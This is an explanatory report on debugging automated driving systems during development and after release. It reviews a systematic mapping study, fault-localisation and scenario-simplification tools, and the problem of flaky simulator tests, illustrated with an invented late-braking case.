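# Debugging safety-critical AI systems before and after release, and whether development techniques carry over

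## What debugging involves, and what changes when a system is released

Debugging means finding and removing the cause of a failure in a system. It matters most in safety-critical systems, such as cars, aircraft and medical devices, where a failure can injure or kill someone. Many of these systems now contain artificial intelligence (AI) components, which engineers train on data instead of programming line by line. Developers debug such a system for a long time before they release it. After release it still fails occasionally, often in conditions the developers never tried, and someone has to debug it again. Only some of the techniques used during development still work then.

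Automated driving is the best-documented case. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle in place of a human.

### Testing and debugging

Debugging means finding and fixing the cause of a failure that testing has revealed. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board's entry-level *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024) divides it into three steps: reproducing the failure, diagnosing it and fixing it. A confirmation test then checks that the failure is gone, and regression tests check whether the fix has broken anything that used to work, but neither can prove that no faults remain.

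A failure is incorrect behaviour that somebody observes, such as a car stopping too close to a cyclist. A fault is the underlying defect, which may be in code, rules, parameters, data or the weights of a neural network (the numbers adjusted during training). Some faults cause a failure every time the code runs, some do so only in particular circumstances, and some never do. *Automatic Software Repair* (Monperrus, 2018), a survey of methods that fix software without human help, describes a stage between fault and failure in which an incorrect internal state spreads through the program before anyone notices. In a driving system, that stage can last for seconds and involve several components, which is a large part of why such systems are difficult to debug.

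### How a driving system works

A typical ADS has four modules, which Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a research review from the University of Sheffield, describe roughly as follows:

- Perception combines data from cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and other sensors into a description of the surroundings.
- Localisation works out where the vehicle is.
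- Planning computes a short path towards the destination.
- Control turns that path into speed and steering instructions.

Real systems have more parts. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) adds a stage that predicts what other road users will do. The typical architecture in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) has eight computer-vision components in perception alone.

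"Localisation" has two meanings in this field. It can name the module that finds the vehicle's position on the road or, in debugging, the process of narrowing a failure down to the part of the system responsible. "Fault localisation" always has the second meaning.

The modules work in a closed loop, so what the car does changes what it senses next. Each module runs hundreds or thousands of times during one short drive. If the car brakes a little late, the next camera image shows the cyclist a little nearer, and this affects every later calculation. A small early error can therefore lead to the same near miss as a large late one. A recording of a drive matches only the actions the car took, because software that braked earlier would have received different images.

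Some developers replace the chain of modules with a single neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path or steering commands. Such *end-to-end* systems go back at least to ALVINN, a 1989 network that used 29 hidden units to turn a coarse camera image and laser ranges into a steering direction. Modern versions are much larger, and they lack the boundaries between modules where an engineer could check intermediate results. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, describe the usual way to fix such systems as repeated rounds of data collection and retraining "guided mainly by best guesses". They intervened more directly by breaking the network's internal activity down into recognisable concepts and suppressing those associated with bad decisions. This improved measures such as collision avoidance without retraining.

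Modules make a failure easier to trace, but tracing it can still be difficult. Kapse points out that if perception misreads a traffic light, planning may compute a path into a collision even though planning itself has no fault. The two designs can also be combined. According to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on an industry summit in Japan, NVIDIA's in-car design runs a classical stack beside a learned reasoning model, and an arbitration layer picks between the paths they propose. An engineer debugging that car would first have to find out which path the layer picked and whether it was the right choice.

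### Four tasks and one late stop

Shaw and colleagues divide ADS debugging into four tasks and formally define each. An invented failure illustrates them. On a wet evening, a car drives at 36 kilometres per hour (ten metres per second) along a street with a bus, two pedestrians and a parked van. A cyclist rides out from behind the van in front of the car, which brakes too late and stops half a metre from her instead of the required two metres.

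**Simplification** means finding a minimal subset *E′* of the set *E* of things in the scene with which the failure still occurs. The engineer rebuilds the scene in a simulator and removes the bus, and the car still brakes late. Removing the pedestrians makes no difference. Without the van the car brakes in time, so the engineer puts the van back. The recording can be shortened in the same way, since perhaps only the last four of its forty seconds matter. However, removing one road user can change what the others do. If the bus had held the cyclist up, removing it would let her cross earlier and never meet the car, and the engineer might wrongly suspect the software of mishandling buses. Shaw and colleagues define simplification separately because it finds what triggers the failure in the scene but does not yet find the fault in the car.

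**Fault localisation** is the task of finding a minimal subset *C′* of the system's parts *C* without which the failure would not occur. The parts may be modules, single messages between modules, or lines of code and parameters. The engineer cannot remove perception to see whether the car still brakes late, because the car would not drive at all. Instead, the engineer feeds planning the cyclist's true position in place of perception's output. The car then brakes in time, which rules out planning and control as the source of the fault. The messages from perception contain no cyclist for a full second after she reappears, because a parameter makes the tracking code report a new object only after ten detections in a row, which takes a second at ten images per second.

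A different fault could have produced the same late stop, and a bystander could not tell the two faults apart. Shaw and colleagues describe a car that hits the vehicle ahead, either because perception missed the vehicle or because a misconfigured control module never sent the brake command.

An **explanation** is an account, in terms a person can follow, of why the failure occurs and how it spreads through the system. The tracking code dropped the cyclist when the van hid her. When she reappeared, the code treated her as a new object and waited for ten detections, during which the car covered ten metres. The planning code then received her position too late for a normal stop. A good explanation would also record that somebody chose ten detections so that the car would not brake for reflections and spray.

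**Repair.** The last task is to find a minimal set of modifications *M* to the faulty parts that yields a system *S′* in which the failure no longer occurs. The engineer lowers ten to three, and the late stop disappears. But the formal definition sets no condition on the rest of the car's behaviour, and a car that waits for only three detections may start braking for spray. Monperrus supplies the missing half. A repair needs one check that detects the original failure and another that detects new ones, which he calls the bug oracle and the regression oracle. (An oracle is anything that can tell a right result from a wrong one.)

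The fault in this example was easier to fix than many real ones because it lay in a single number. If the vision network had failed to recognise cyclists seen from the side in rain, lowering a number would not have fixed it. The National Academies describe a learned component's training examples as its specification, so a gap in the examples is a gap in the specification. One remedy is to add data and retrain the network, but this can also change how it responds to any other input.

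### Repair and run-time correction

The manufacturer could protect the cyclist without changing the tracking code. It could add a monitor that reads the radar distance directly and brakes hard whenever a collision is close, regardless of what path planning has computed. The car would then stop in time, but the tracking code would still lose track of the next cyclist in the same way.

Shaw and colleagues take their names for this difference from another survey, Gazzola, Micucci and Mariani's *Automatic Software Repair* (2019), in which software *healing* corrects the state of a system while it runs and software *repair* changes the code so that the behaviour is right in all later runs. Monperrus counts both as repair, but separates "behavioral repair", which changes the program, from "state repair", which changes the running state and so can only happen at run time. *Characterizing Self-Healing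 Software Systems* reserves "self-healing" for techniques that try to eliminate or mitigate the root cause, which is nearly the opposite of how Shaw and colleagues use "healing". To avoid confusion, this report uses *repair* for a lasting change that removes a fault from all later runs, and *run-time correction* for overriding an unsafe output while the system operates, which leaves the fault in place.

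Run-time correction requires an on-board monitor that recognises the wrong state as it arises. Monperrus notes that this rules out the developer's usual check, a suite of tests with known answers. The monitor in the car has no known answer to compare with, so it has to rely on general conditions, such as a minimum distance.

### What changes at release

The fault in the tracking code is the same after release, but the people who have to deal with it are in a different position. The first difference is in what they can see.

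During development, an engineer has the source code and training data, and can halt the program to inspect its internal states. The manufacturer keeps the code and data after release, but a car in service may record only some of its internal messages, so the second in which it failed to detect a cyclist may be missing. An accident investigator may have only a recording. Shaw and colleagues note that the people who debug a deployed system may not have helped design it, so they often need more general methods. Even the manufacturer can end up examining the wrong version of a model. *日経ビジネス電子版 Special* reports that NVIDIA's largest driving model has 34 billion parameters and that engineers compress it to about 2 billion for use in a car. A fault introduced during compression would not appear in the large model.

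Failures are also harder to repeat after release. Even in the laboratory, the order in which an operating system schedules tasks can change the outcome of a simulated drive. After release, the street, the light and the exact timing are gone as well. In *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017), Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues examined 119 reports from users of desktop and web software and judged 70% of the faults inherently hard to detect before release, because the test environment could not produce the conditions, nobody knew of them, or there were too many combinations to try. The percentage rests on the researchers' reading of bug reports and should not be applied to cars. A fault that is hard to detect is also not always hard to repeat, since a failure that needs one rare combination of settings may take a minute to reproduce once the combination is known. The study's useful idea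 is the *failure context*, the specific state that the surroundings must be in for the failure to occur. After release, someone has to recover that context from whatever the car recorded.

Release also affects who may change the system. During development, a developer can lower the tracking parameter in an afternoon and restore it the next morning. Once the car carries passengers, the manufacturer answers to regulators, who can intervene themselves. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways after they had entered work zones, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo paused freeway rides in every market. The company said it had "temporarily restricted freeway operations" (AFP, 2026, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California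 ban*). Such a restriction shrinks the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to operate. It keeps the cars away from the conditions in which they fail, but it is not a repair or a run-time correction, and the fault still has to be found.

Changes after release can also call more safety evidence into question, since little exists early in development. By release, the manufacturer may have built a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The National Academies describe a practice in which every claim in that argument needs support and engineers document all changes, including maintenance. Much of the evidence concerns one version of the software. Lowering a value from ten to three creates another version, and someone must decide how much of the old evidence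 still applies.

Some evidence also becomes available only after release. Developers test whether a learned component can flag unfamiliar objects by showing it a sample of them, but no one can check before deployment whether the sample resembles what the car will encounter. The National Academies conclude that systems in open surroundings need an "outer loop" of detecting what is new, collecting data on it, and retraining. On that view, some debugging after release is part of the design, however careful the development was.

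Finally, a fix made after release has to reach every vehicle in the fleet, often by over-the-air update, and work on every version of the hardware. During development, the engineer corrects only one build and perhaps a few test cars.

### Three tests of transfer

A development technique *transfers* if it is still useful on a system in service. "Useful" can mean several things, and a technique may manage one of them without the others. Three tests keep them apart:

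1. **The technique runs on what is available after release.** A method that needs every internal message fails here if the car saved only video and speed.
2. **It finds or fixes real field faults.** Researchers often plant artificial faults in a system to try out a method. Success on those is encouraging, but the faults that survive into service have already escaped the developers' own tests and may be of another kind.
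3. **The resulting fix holds in service.** The failure stays away across the fleet, and the change brings no serious regressions.

Each test requires evidence that is harder to obtain than the last. A demonstration on recorded data can show whether a technique runs. To show that it finds real faults, researchers need failures from service whose causes have been independently established. They can tell whether a fix holds only after the system has spent time on the road. In the invented case, scenario simplification would meet the first test if the recording were good enough to rebuild the street in a simulator. Substituting the cyclist's true position would meet the second by leading to the tracking parameter. Changing that parameter to three could still fail the third test on the first night of heavy spray.

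## Why research concentrates on the development phase

There is little research evidence on the three tests of transfer. In January 2026 Shaw and colleagues published the first systematic mapping study of ADS debugging. A mapping study collects the papers on a topic and sorts them by type to show where research is concentrated and where it is missing. Only fifteen papers qualified. Shaw and colleagues concluded that the field puts a "strong emphasis" on debugging during development, with comparatively few studies of systems in service. Their count supports that conclusion only weakly, though it does show a clear gap in one task, repair.

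### From 6,641 records to fifteen papers

Shaw and colleagues started from three papers that one of them already knew, expanded these to 22 candidates and kept ten as seeds. They took search terms from the seeds' titles, abstracts and keywords. Each search paired a term for automated driving with a term for debugging, such as "diagnose", "causal" or "repair". They searched OpenAlex, an index of more than 250 million scholarly works, for English-language primary studies from January 2015 to February 2025 and found 6,641 records.

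The search returned too many papers to check by hand, so the reviewers screened the 2,000 that OpenAlex ranked as most relevant. Two reviewers judged every title separately and dropped a paper only if both rejected it, which left 117. The team then read the abstracts, followed by the full texts, discussed the doubtful cases, and kept fourteen papers. They found one more search term, "root cause", through the reference lists of those fourteen, and a second full round with that term added one paper.

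The weakest step is cutting the ranked list at 2,000, which left about 70% of the records unread. Shaw and colleagues defend the cut by noting that all ten seeds ranked in the top 1,300. But the seeds had supplied the search terms, so a relevance ranking would place them high anyway. A useful paper that used different vocabulary could rank 3,000th or not match the search terms.

### Seven papers against five

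Shaw and colleagues assign seven of the fifteen papers to development and five to post-deployment, and leave three unassigned. Two of the three survey past bugs and fixes in driving software, and the other traces traffic violations in simulated tests to the module that caused them. Seven to five is a thin majority; twelve tosses of a fair coin give seven or more heads about 39% of the time.

Two of the seven are also doubtful. Shaw and colleagues list ACAV, a tool that picks out the events leading up to a recorded accident, under development, but they cite it as an example of a post-deployment framework when they discuss the two phases. They also list a diagnosis system that Fang and colleagues published in 2020 under development, although they write that its neural network diagnoses faults "in operation". Elsewhere they describe the same paper as a study of planner settings, which would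 be development work, but that description is probably a mistake because it fits the next paper on their list much better.

The count moves as follows:

| Sorting | Development | Post-deployment | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Shaw and colleagues list the papers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| ACAV moves to post-deployment | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| ACAV and the 2020 diagnosis system both move | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Both move, and the violation-tracing paper joins development | 6 | 7 | 2 |
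| Neither moves, and the violation-tracing paper joins development | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Two judgement calls are therefore enough to shift the majority from development to post-deployment. Shaw and colleagues base their claim on a table of extracted data, released separately as *ADS Debugging Systematic Mapping Study Data Extraction Results* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2025). The table covers the same fifteen papers, so it would not enlarge the sample even if its labels differed.

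Sorting the papers by task gives a firmer result. Three of the fifteen present repair methods, all for use during development. One method reorders the rules that decide which driving function takes priority, another adjusts parameters in the planner, and the third helps developers catch logic errors in control code while they are still writing it. None of the five post-deployment papers presents a repair method, and neither does ACAV or the 2020 diagnosis system, so reclassifying those two would not change the result. Three is a small number, and the third method barely counts as repair. Still, several of these researchers tried to work out why a deployed system failed without trying to fix it.

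Papers labelled post-deployment also did not necessarily study a car in service. Shaw and colleagues separately record whether each paper used real-world data or surroundings, or only a laboratory or simulator. Only two of the five post-deployment papers used real-world data or surroundings. One explains the crash of an autonomous race car, rather than a car in ordinary service, and the other presents a framework for finding the faulty module. The other three are laboratory work. In one, the researchers fed faulty data into a camera system and used the other sensors to detect it. The proportion is about the same among the development papers, where three of the seven used real-world material, and failures from real service are scarce in both groups.

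### What the selection rules leave out

The fifteen papers also reflect what Shaw and colleagues chose to look for. The researchers exclude run-time correction because they consider it part of fault tolerance, and this rule probably does the most to lower the number of post-deployment papers.

They also exclude end-to-end systems, arguing that debugging a single large network mostly resembles debugging any other network, and that many existing techniques need access to separate modules. Motzkus and Bernhard's method, which suppresses concepts inside such a network, would not have qualified even if it had appeared in time.

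Shaw and colleagues also exclude general neural-network repair unless researchers applied it specifically to driving. They discuss two papers on correcting the weights of perception networks but do not count them among the fifteen. These tools work on a trained network and its training data, which a developer has and an outsider usually does not. Including them would probably have increased the concentration on development, so the exclusions do not all skew the result in the same direction.

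The study also covers only on-road driving and is meant to include only peer-reviewed papers, although one of the fifteen is a preprint. The peer-review rule excludes work that companies do internally. An engineer who traces a robotaxi's failure and ships a fix has little reason to write a paper about it, and may not have permission to.

Finally, people who work on released systems often use different words, and Shaw and colleagues' search string contains no term such as "incident", "recall", "monitoring" or "update". The search found no experience reports from industry, but at least one exists in a related area. Nouri's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data*, which Volvo Cars supported, includes a 2022 industrial report on continuously monitoring, improving and deploying automated driving features. That report might not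 have met Shaw and colleagues' definition of debugging, but a search that used the vocabulary of operations would probably have found more post-deployment work, though how much more is unknown.

### Test failures, open software and private fleets

Research on repair certainly seems to concentrate on the development phase, and other debugging research may too. Shaw and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that safety-critical software has to pass rigorous testing, which is likely to produce many failing test cases. This explanation is convincing, though incomplete, because a failing simulator test includes its scenario, so a researcher can rerun it the same afternoon. A fleet produces failures less often and may not record what the engineer needs, as the late stop for the cyclist showed.

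Their second explanation is that developers must repeat tests after every fix, which is expensive. That gives manufacturers a strong reason to find faults early, but it is less clear why the expense should deter university researchers, who do not have to pay for the tests. The explanation also applies only to changes. A tool that locates a fault in a released system does not alter the system, so no retesting is needed. The explanation does fit the pattern among the fifteen papers, in which researchers diagnose deployed systems but do not repair them.

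A third explanation is that researchers can get simulators and open-source software more easily than detailed records of failures after release. Five of the ten tools that Shaw and colleagues list are simulation environments. Anyone can download Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open-source driving software, and connect it to CARLA, an open-source simulator. There is no comparable public collection of failures from a commercial fleet that includes the internal messages, software version and eventual fix for each failure.

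*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how outside researchers cope with a shortage of real bugs to study. The team built HINT, a tool that uses large language models (AI systems trained mainly on text and code) to trace a failed drive to the responsible code in Apollo. To measure its accuracy, they needed failures with known causes. They planted 63 faults themselves, for example by inverting a condition or removing a safety check, and added only nine real bugs. They explained that few public bugs are both reproducible and serious enough to matter. The nine came from public changes to Apollo's code, so they may never have caused a problem in a car on the road.

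The imbalance matters because planted faults can be easier to find than real bugs, so testing only on planted faults can overstate how well a tool works. Zheng and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, after telling it which module was at fault. It ranked the right class (a unit of related code) first for 57% of the planted faults, but for only one of the nine real bugs. Not every tool does worse on real bugs, since HINT did slightly better on them than on the planted faults, and nine bugs are too few for a firm conclusion.

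Researchers inside a company can start from different material. For *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues worked with Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which operates driverless haulage trucks at European customer sites. Two of the four researchers are employees of the company. They had bug tickets, vehicle recordings of several gigabytes, the source code as it stood just before each fix, and the fix itself to check answers against. Some tickets gave a time several minutes after the fault began, and some included a wrong theory about the cause. A group of language-model agents used the tickets, recordings and code to produce ranked explanations without running the drive again.

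Seegers and colleagues tested the method on twelve solved incidents. In ten of them, one of the top three explanations named a file that the engineers had changed. It is less clear whether the explanations were right, because one company engineer accepted at least one of the three in nine cases and another in only four. Incidents reach the software team from simulation, test tracks and customer sites. Seegers and colleagues sort the twelve by symptom and type of fault but not by origin, so it is unclear how many were field failures.

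These two projects had nearly the same aim, used similar technology and appeared within months of each other. The project without access to a company's records planted faults in open-source software, while the other worked from real tickets and recordings. Two papers cannot prove a general rule, but they suggest that access to data strongly influences which phase a researcher studies. Both appeared too late to be included in the mapping study, and there seems to be no comparable count of papers since February 2025.

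Companies hold data on failures after release. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, read the voluntary safety reports that developers publish through the US road-safety regulator. In these reports, companies describe how they record and reconstruct crashes and other events and use the results to improve the software, but they write mostly about testing. Companies have obvious reasons to keep the recordings private, including lawsuits, competitors and the privacy of people on the street. Outsiders cannot count how many field failures they hold back.

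The small number of deployed systems may also explain a good part of the pattern. For most of the decade that the mapping study covers, very few driverless cars carried the public, so there was little deployed software to debug. If that is the main reason, post-deployment research should grow as fleets do. Larger fleets alone will not help much if the main reason is private data, and researchers will then need more arrangements like the one at Volvo.

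### The same tilt in neighbouring work

Nouri and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they reviewed what happens when companies apply DevOps to safety-critical functions such as automated driving. In DevOps, development and operation form a continuous loop in which teams build software, release it, watch how it behaves and improve it. The review included industry reports and other material from outside academic journals, which Shaw and colleagues largely excluded. From 319 extracted studies, Nouri and colleagues identified eleven clusters of challenges. Only one cluster is specifically about the operation phase, and it has two groups of proposed solutions, compared with eight for the cluster on safety arguments.

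Their loop has many more safety activities in development than in operation. This describes the work required, not the number of papers, but it suggests a problem with dividing research by phase at all. Every round of the loop after the first begins with either a new function or a bug fix, so a failure seen in service goes back through hazard analysis, design, testing and the safety case. They cite an estimate that updating the safety case for a single bug fix takes up to two weeks. A researcher who studies any of these steps would probably call the work development, even though the failure happened on the road. The same difficulty may explain why ACAV is listed twice.

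Nouri and colleagues also report that peer-reviewed work on the subject is limited, and that they found no criticism of the validity of any challenge or solution in the publications they reviewed. In a mature field, someone would have tried a popular solution and reported that it failed.

Outside driving, *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) found that the tools available to people who maintain neural networks concentrate on building and training models, and often do little to help anyone understand why a model goes wrong. One interviewee complained that tutorials all explain how to build a model but never how to debug it. Another had written scripts to log the details of each failure in a table.

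Zohra and Johnson's interviews are consistent with the mapping study, but they are weak evidence. The recruitment survey drew 228 responses, 172 of which passed an attention check, and only four people have been interviewed so far. All four are academic researchers, and one also has industry experience. Many of the problems the interviewees described, such as badly formatted input data and unstable training, arise during model development. People who maintain a network inside a released product might report different problems.

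Shaw and colleagues write that several studies have shown that development-phase techniques can work after deployment with some adaptation, but they cite none in that sentence. The nearest citation, in the sentence before, is to ACAV, which is a poor example of adaptation because its makers designed it from the start to read accident recordings.

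## Reproducing a field failure and locating its cause

Engineers usually try to reproduce a field failure before looking for the fault. During development, this can be as simple as rerunning the test that failed. After release, they have only the data the vehicle saved, and techniques differ greatly in which data they need. Some need a copy of the software's memory, others need the positions of everyone on the street, and a few can work from an ordinary log.

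### Reloading a saved state

The most exact way to reproduce a failure is to save the state of the software as it fails. Minnerup, Lenz, Kessler and Knoll did this in 2016 by serialising software components, which means writing everything a component holds in memory to a file. Shaw and colleagues explain that a developer can later load the file, run only the processing cycles around the failure, and step through the code with every variable as it was at the time. This can trace the failure to a single line of code. The developer can also edit the saved state and rerun the software until the failure disappears, which shows the value the failure depended on.

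In the late stop for the cyclist, a file saved half a second after she reappeared would show her as a new object with five detections. Without having to reconstruct the street, the developer would see the tracking code compare five with the required ten and leave her out of the message to planning.

However, the car has to save such a file before anyone knows that it will matter, perhaps by holding the last few seconds in memory and storing them whenever it brakes hard. The manufacturer also has to keep every released build, since a saved state normally works only with the version that wrote it. Reloading one component repeats only that component's calculation, so it can show why the tracking code delayed reporting the cyclist, but not whether the car would have stopped in time if the code had reported her at once. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method for planning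 software, which extracts tests that run the planning module alone and give the same result each time. To find out what the whole car would have done, the engineer needs surroundings that respond to the car.

### Rebuilding the event in a simulator

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs accidents in a simulator from driving logs. The driving software records the car's position and the outlines of the vehicles around it. *ROCAS* converts these to coordinates on the simulator's map, and the simulator then moves the other road users along their recorded paths. Feng and colleagues keep only the last 30 seconds before an accident, about 30 megabytes of data, so a released car could plausibly store that much for every hard stop.

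The car's list of objects comes from its own perception, so a scene rebuilt from the messages recorded during the late stop would contain a cyclist who vanishes behind the van and reappears a second late. The engineer could fill the gap from the raw camera images, if the car saved any. But the simulator also has to reproduce the rain and the half-hidden bicycle well enough for perception to fail in the same way.

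Feng and colleagues did not face this problem because their accidents happened in a simulator. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how to recreate a street accident in a simulator, which is the hard step after release.

### Removing road users

Once the failure happens in the simulator, the engineer can simplify the scene. *Delta debugging* reruns a failing test with parts of its input removed and keeps each removal after which the test still fails. *Less is More* (Arcaini, Zhang and Ishikawa, 2022) uses the same principle, and Shaw and colleagues describe it as reducing the traffic in a scenario to the participants the failure requires. The engineer needs a scenario that fails in simulation and a copy of the driving software that runs there, but no access to the software's internal messages.

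Suppose a car pulls out of a side road and hits a van. The scene also contains a lorry in front of the van, a hatchback behind it, a motorcycle and a pedestrian. An engineer can remove these five road users one at a time, as with the bus and the pedestrians in the late stop, and rerun the scene after each removal. After five runs, only the lorry and the van are left, because removing either one prevents the collision.

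The lorry may have blocked the car's view of the van. But if the simulated traffic reacts to its surroundings, the lorry may only have delayed the van, which would otherwise have passed the side road before the car pulled out. The engineer can tell which explanation is right by removing the lorry and forcing the van to keep its original path and speed. If the car still hits the van, the lorry affected only the van's timing, and the simplified scene needs just the van. If the car waits, the lorry affected the car's perception or decision-making.

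If road users are forced to follow recorded paths, a van will not brake for a car that pulls out in front of it, though most drivers would. An engineer may need to run the scene twice, once with fixed paths and once with road users that can react.

Removing one road user per run is slow in heavy traffic. If a scene has sixteen road users and only one matters, trying them all takes sixteen runs. Delta debugging is faster because it removes large groups first. Discarding half the remaining road users at a time would find the one that matters in four to eight runs.

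### Why the same test gives different results

Delta debugging relies on an unchanged test giving the same result each time, but tests in driving simulators do not always do so. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran each of 128 scenarios, about five minutes long, ten times in the CARLA simulator and counted safety violations such as collisions and ignored red lights. In 40 of the scenarios (31.3%), the counts differed between runs, although neither the scenario nor the driving software had changed. Programmers call such tests *flaky*. Collisions with other vehicles, which are among the failures engineers most want to reproduce, varied the most.

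In one scenario, the car met a red car at a four-way stop. In some runs it crossed safely. In others it hit the red car, the two blocked each other, or the car tried to force its way out of such a deadlock and struck a motorcyclist as well. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that tiny differences in the vehicles' positions grew until the outcome changed. In their most variable scenario, the car did the same thing every time, passing straight through a street barrier because of a bug. Only the number of collisions that the simulator reported varied, from none to five.

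Several causes are likely. A simulator runs many tasks at once, and the operating system may finish them in a different order each time. Computers round fractions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Some simulator code may also follow the computer's clock instead of simulated time. CARLA also runs on a game engine, whose designers may prioritize fast graphics over repeatable results. The lightweight simulator MetaDrive gave no flaky results in 200 scenarios, but it has no pedestrians or cyclists, so it could not reproduce the late stop.

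A follow-up study by the same team, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin's *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a newer version of CARLA with short routes, each built around one dangerous event. In CARLA, 43.6% of scenarios were flaky, and runs of the same scenario diverged within ten seconds. In MetaDrive, 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The CARLA figures from the two studies come from different scenarios and versions of the driving software, so they do not show that the simulator has become less reliable. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, had already found that flaky results were common across two simulators and five test arrangements.

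The driving software also adds variation because its modules run in parallel. Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, ran the same scenario twice with Apollo and found that the planning module did its calculations at different times and places, so a given message from the first drive had no exact counterpart in the second. They therefore match messages approximately, treating two as equivalent if the car's position, speed and acceleration fall within the same small intervals, for example 20 centimetres for position.

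Flaky results make failing scenarios much harder to simplify. Suppose a failure occurs in seven runs out of ten, and the engineer tests the removal of ten irrelevant road users with one run each. Each run has a 30% chance of not showing the failure by luck, in which case the engineer wrongly puts the road user back. The chance of getting all ten right is below 3%, and on average three irrelevant road users will remain. Repeating each test helps but multiplies the number of runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) studies this problem in a lift dispatcher, a mobile robot and a robot arm. The lift's simulator is fully repeatable, but the dispatcher searches for good assignments partly at random, so a better simulator would not have removed the variation.

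A field failure is even harder to reproduce. If the system does not fail in a rebuilt scene, the engineer cannot tell whether the reconstruction is wrong or the simulation happened to run differently that time.

### Why ranking code by coverage fails

Once a failure recurs often enough, the engineer can start looking for the fault. In ordinary software, a common first step is *spectrum-based fault localisation*, which compares the lines of code that run in failing tests with those that run in passing ones. A popular formula, Tarantula, gives each line a score of *f* / (*f* + *p*), where *f* is the share of failing tests that run the line and *p* is the share of passing tests that do. A line that runs in 80% of failing tests and 10% of passing ones scores 0.89, which puts it near the top of the list of lines to inspect.

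In a driving system, almost every drive runs the main code of every module hundreds of times. For most lines *f* and *p* are therefore both 1, and the score is 0.5 whether the line is faulty or not. For example, the tracking code that waits for ten detections runs both on a dry afternoon and on the wet evening of the late stop.

According to Wan and colleagues, the underlying problem is that a simulator test labels a whole drive as pass or fail, while the ranking requires a label for each calculation. A drive may contain thousands of correct calculations and a few wrong ones, and a "fail" for the drive marks them all as suspect.

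The ranking can still work if something else isolates the wrong calculation first. Wan and colleagues tried this on a bug that made Apollo stop for two obstacles fully outside its lane. They used their own tool to pick out one faulty run of the planning module, then compared it with a correct run from a similar scene. Only 53 of about 400,000 lines ran only in the faulty case. They included the check on whether the car had enough room to pass. (The formula in the paper appears upside down and would give these lines the lowest score, but the text makes the intended ranking clear.) This is one bug, and its faulty calculation took a different route through the code. The comparison would not single out a wrong number in code that runs in both cases.

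### Replacing a module's output with the truth

Wan and colleagues' tool, DVCA, finds that wrong calculation by working out what would have happened if one module had been right. Their motivating example is the 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The car detected her 5.2 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her. Each change cleared her movement history, so the car failed to predict that she would walk into its path.

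DVCA automates the kind of substitution that exposed the tracking fault in the late stop, replacing a module's output with an ideal one. The simulator knows where everything is and where it will go, so it can supply perfect outputs for perception, prediction and localisation. For control, it moves the car exactly along the planned path. The tool then works through the modules in order:

1. It makes everything except planning ideal and runs the scene again. If the car still breaks a rule, planning is at fault, because nobody has a perfect planner to substitute.
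2. If the car now behaves, the tool goes back to the original software and makes one module at a time ideal, until it finds one whose replacement prevents the failure.
3. It searches for the last moment at which correct output from that module would still have saved the situation. Each run halves the remaining stretch of the drive, so about eleven runs are enough for 1,200 messages.

If planning is at fault, the third step is simpler, and the tool reports the first planned path that breaks a driving rule.

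Wan and colleagues tested DVCA on Apollo 7.0 in the LGSVL simulator. From 9,711 merged changes to Apollo's code, they managed to rebuild six bugs that cause bad driving, and they added two that an earlier testing tool had found. DVCA identified the right module and message for all eight. It took about 17 minutes for the one perception bug and under four minutes for each of the seven planning bugs, whereas an experienced team member might need half a day or more to understand a single drive. On planted faults, it always identified the right module and missed the right message once, by less than a second.

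These results are impressive, but the test conditions favored the method. The simulator supplied everyone's true position without error, and seven of the eight real bugs were in planning, where DVCA stops early. After release, nobody has a perfect record of where everyone was. The manufacturer could label the recording by hand or work out the cyclist's earlier positions from later images where the cyclist is plainly visible, but any mistake in those positions could put the blame on the wrong module. Wan and colleagues did not run the tool on the Uber crash or any other real road event.

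DVCA also assumes that only one module is at fault. Wan and colleagues defend this by calculating that if a car drives 18,000 miles between failures, two independent faults in the same mile are extremely unlikely. But faults in a driving system may not be independent. An unstable classification may be harmless unless the prediction module discards an object's history each time its label changes. The Uber crash looks more like this interaction than like two unrelated faults.

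### Changing the scene, then the settings

Feng and colleagues look for two causes of each accident, one in the scene and one in the software's settings. In their worked example, a car brakes sharply in the middle of a roundabout for no obvious reason and risks being hit from behind. The car runs LAV, a research system that won a CARLA competition in 2021.

ROCAS first searches for the smallest change to the scene that prevents the accident, without changing the software. It may move, slow down or remove a vehicle, and it tries objects close to the car and in front of it first. In the roundabout case, removing a red truck prevents the accident. The search gives the engineer a trigger and a nearly identical drive in which nothing goes wrong.

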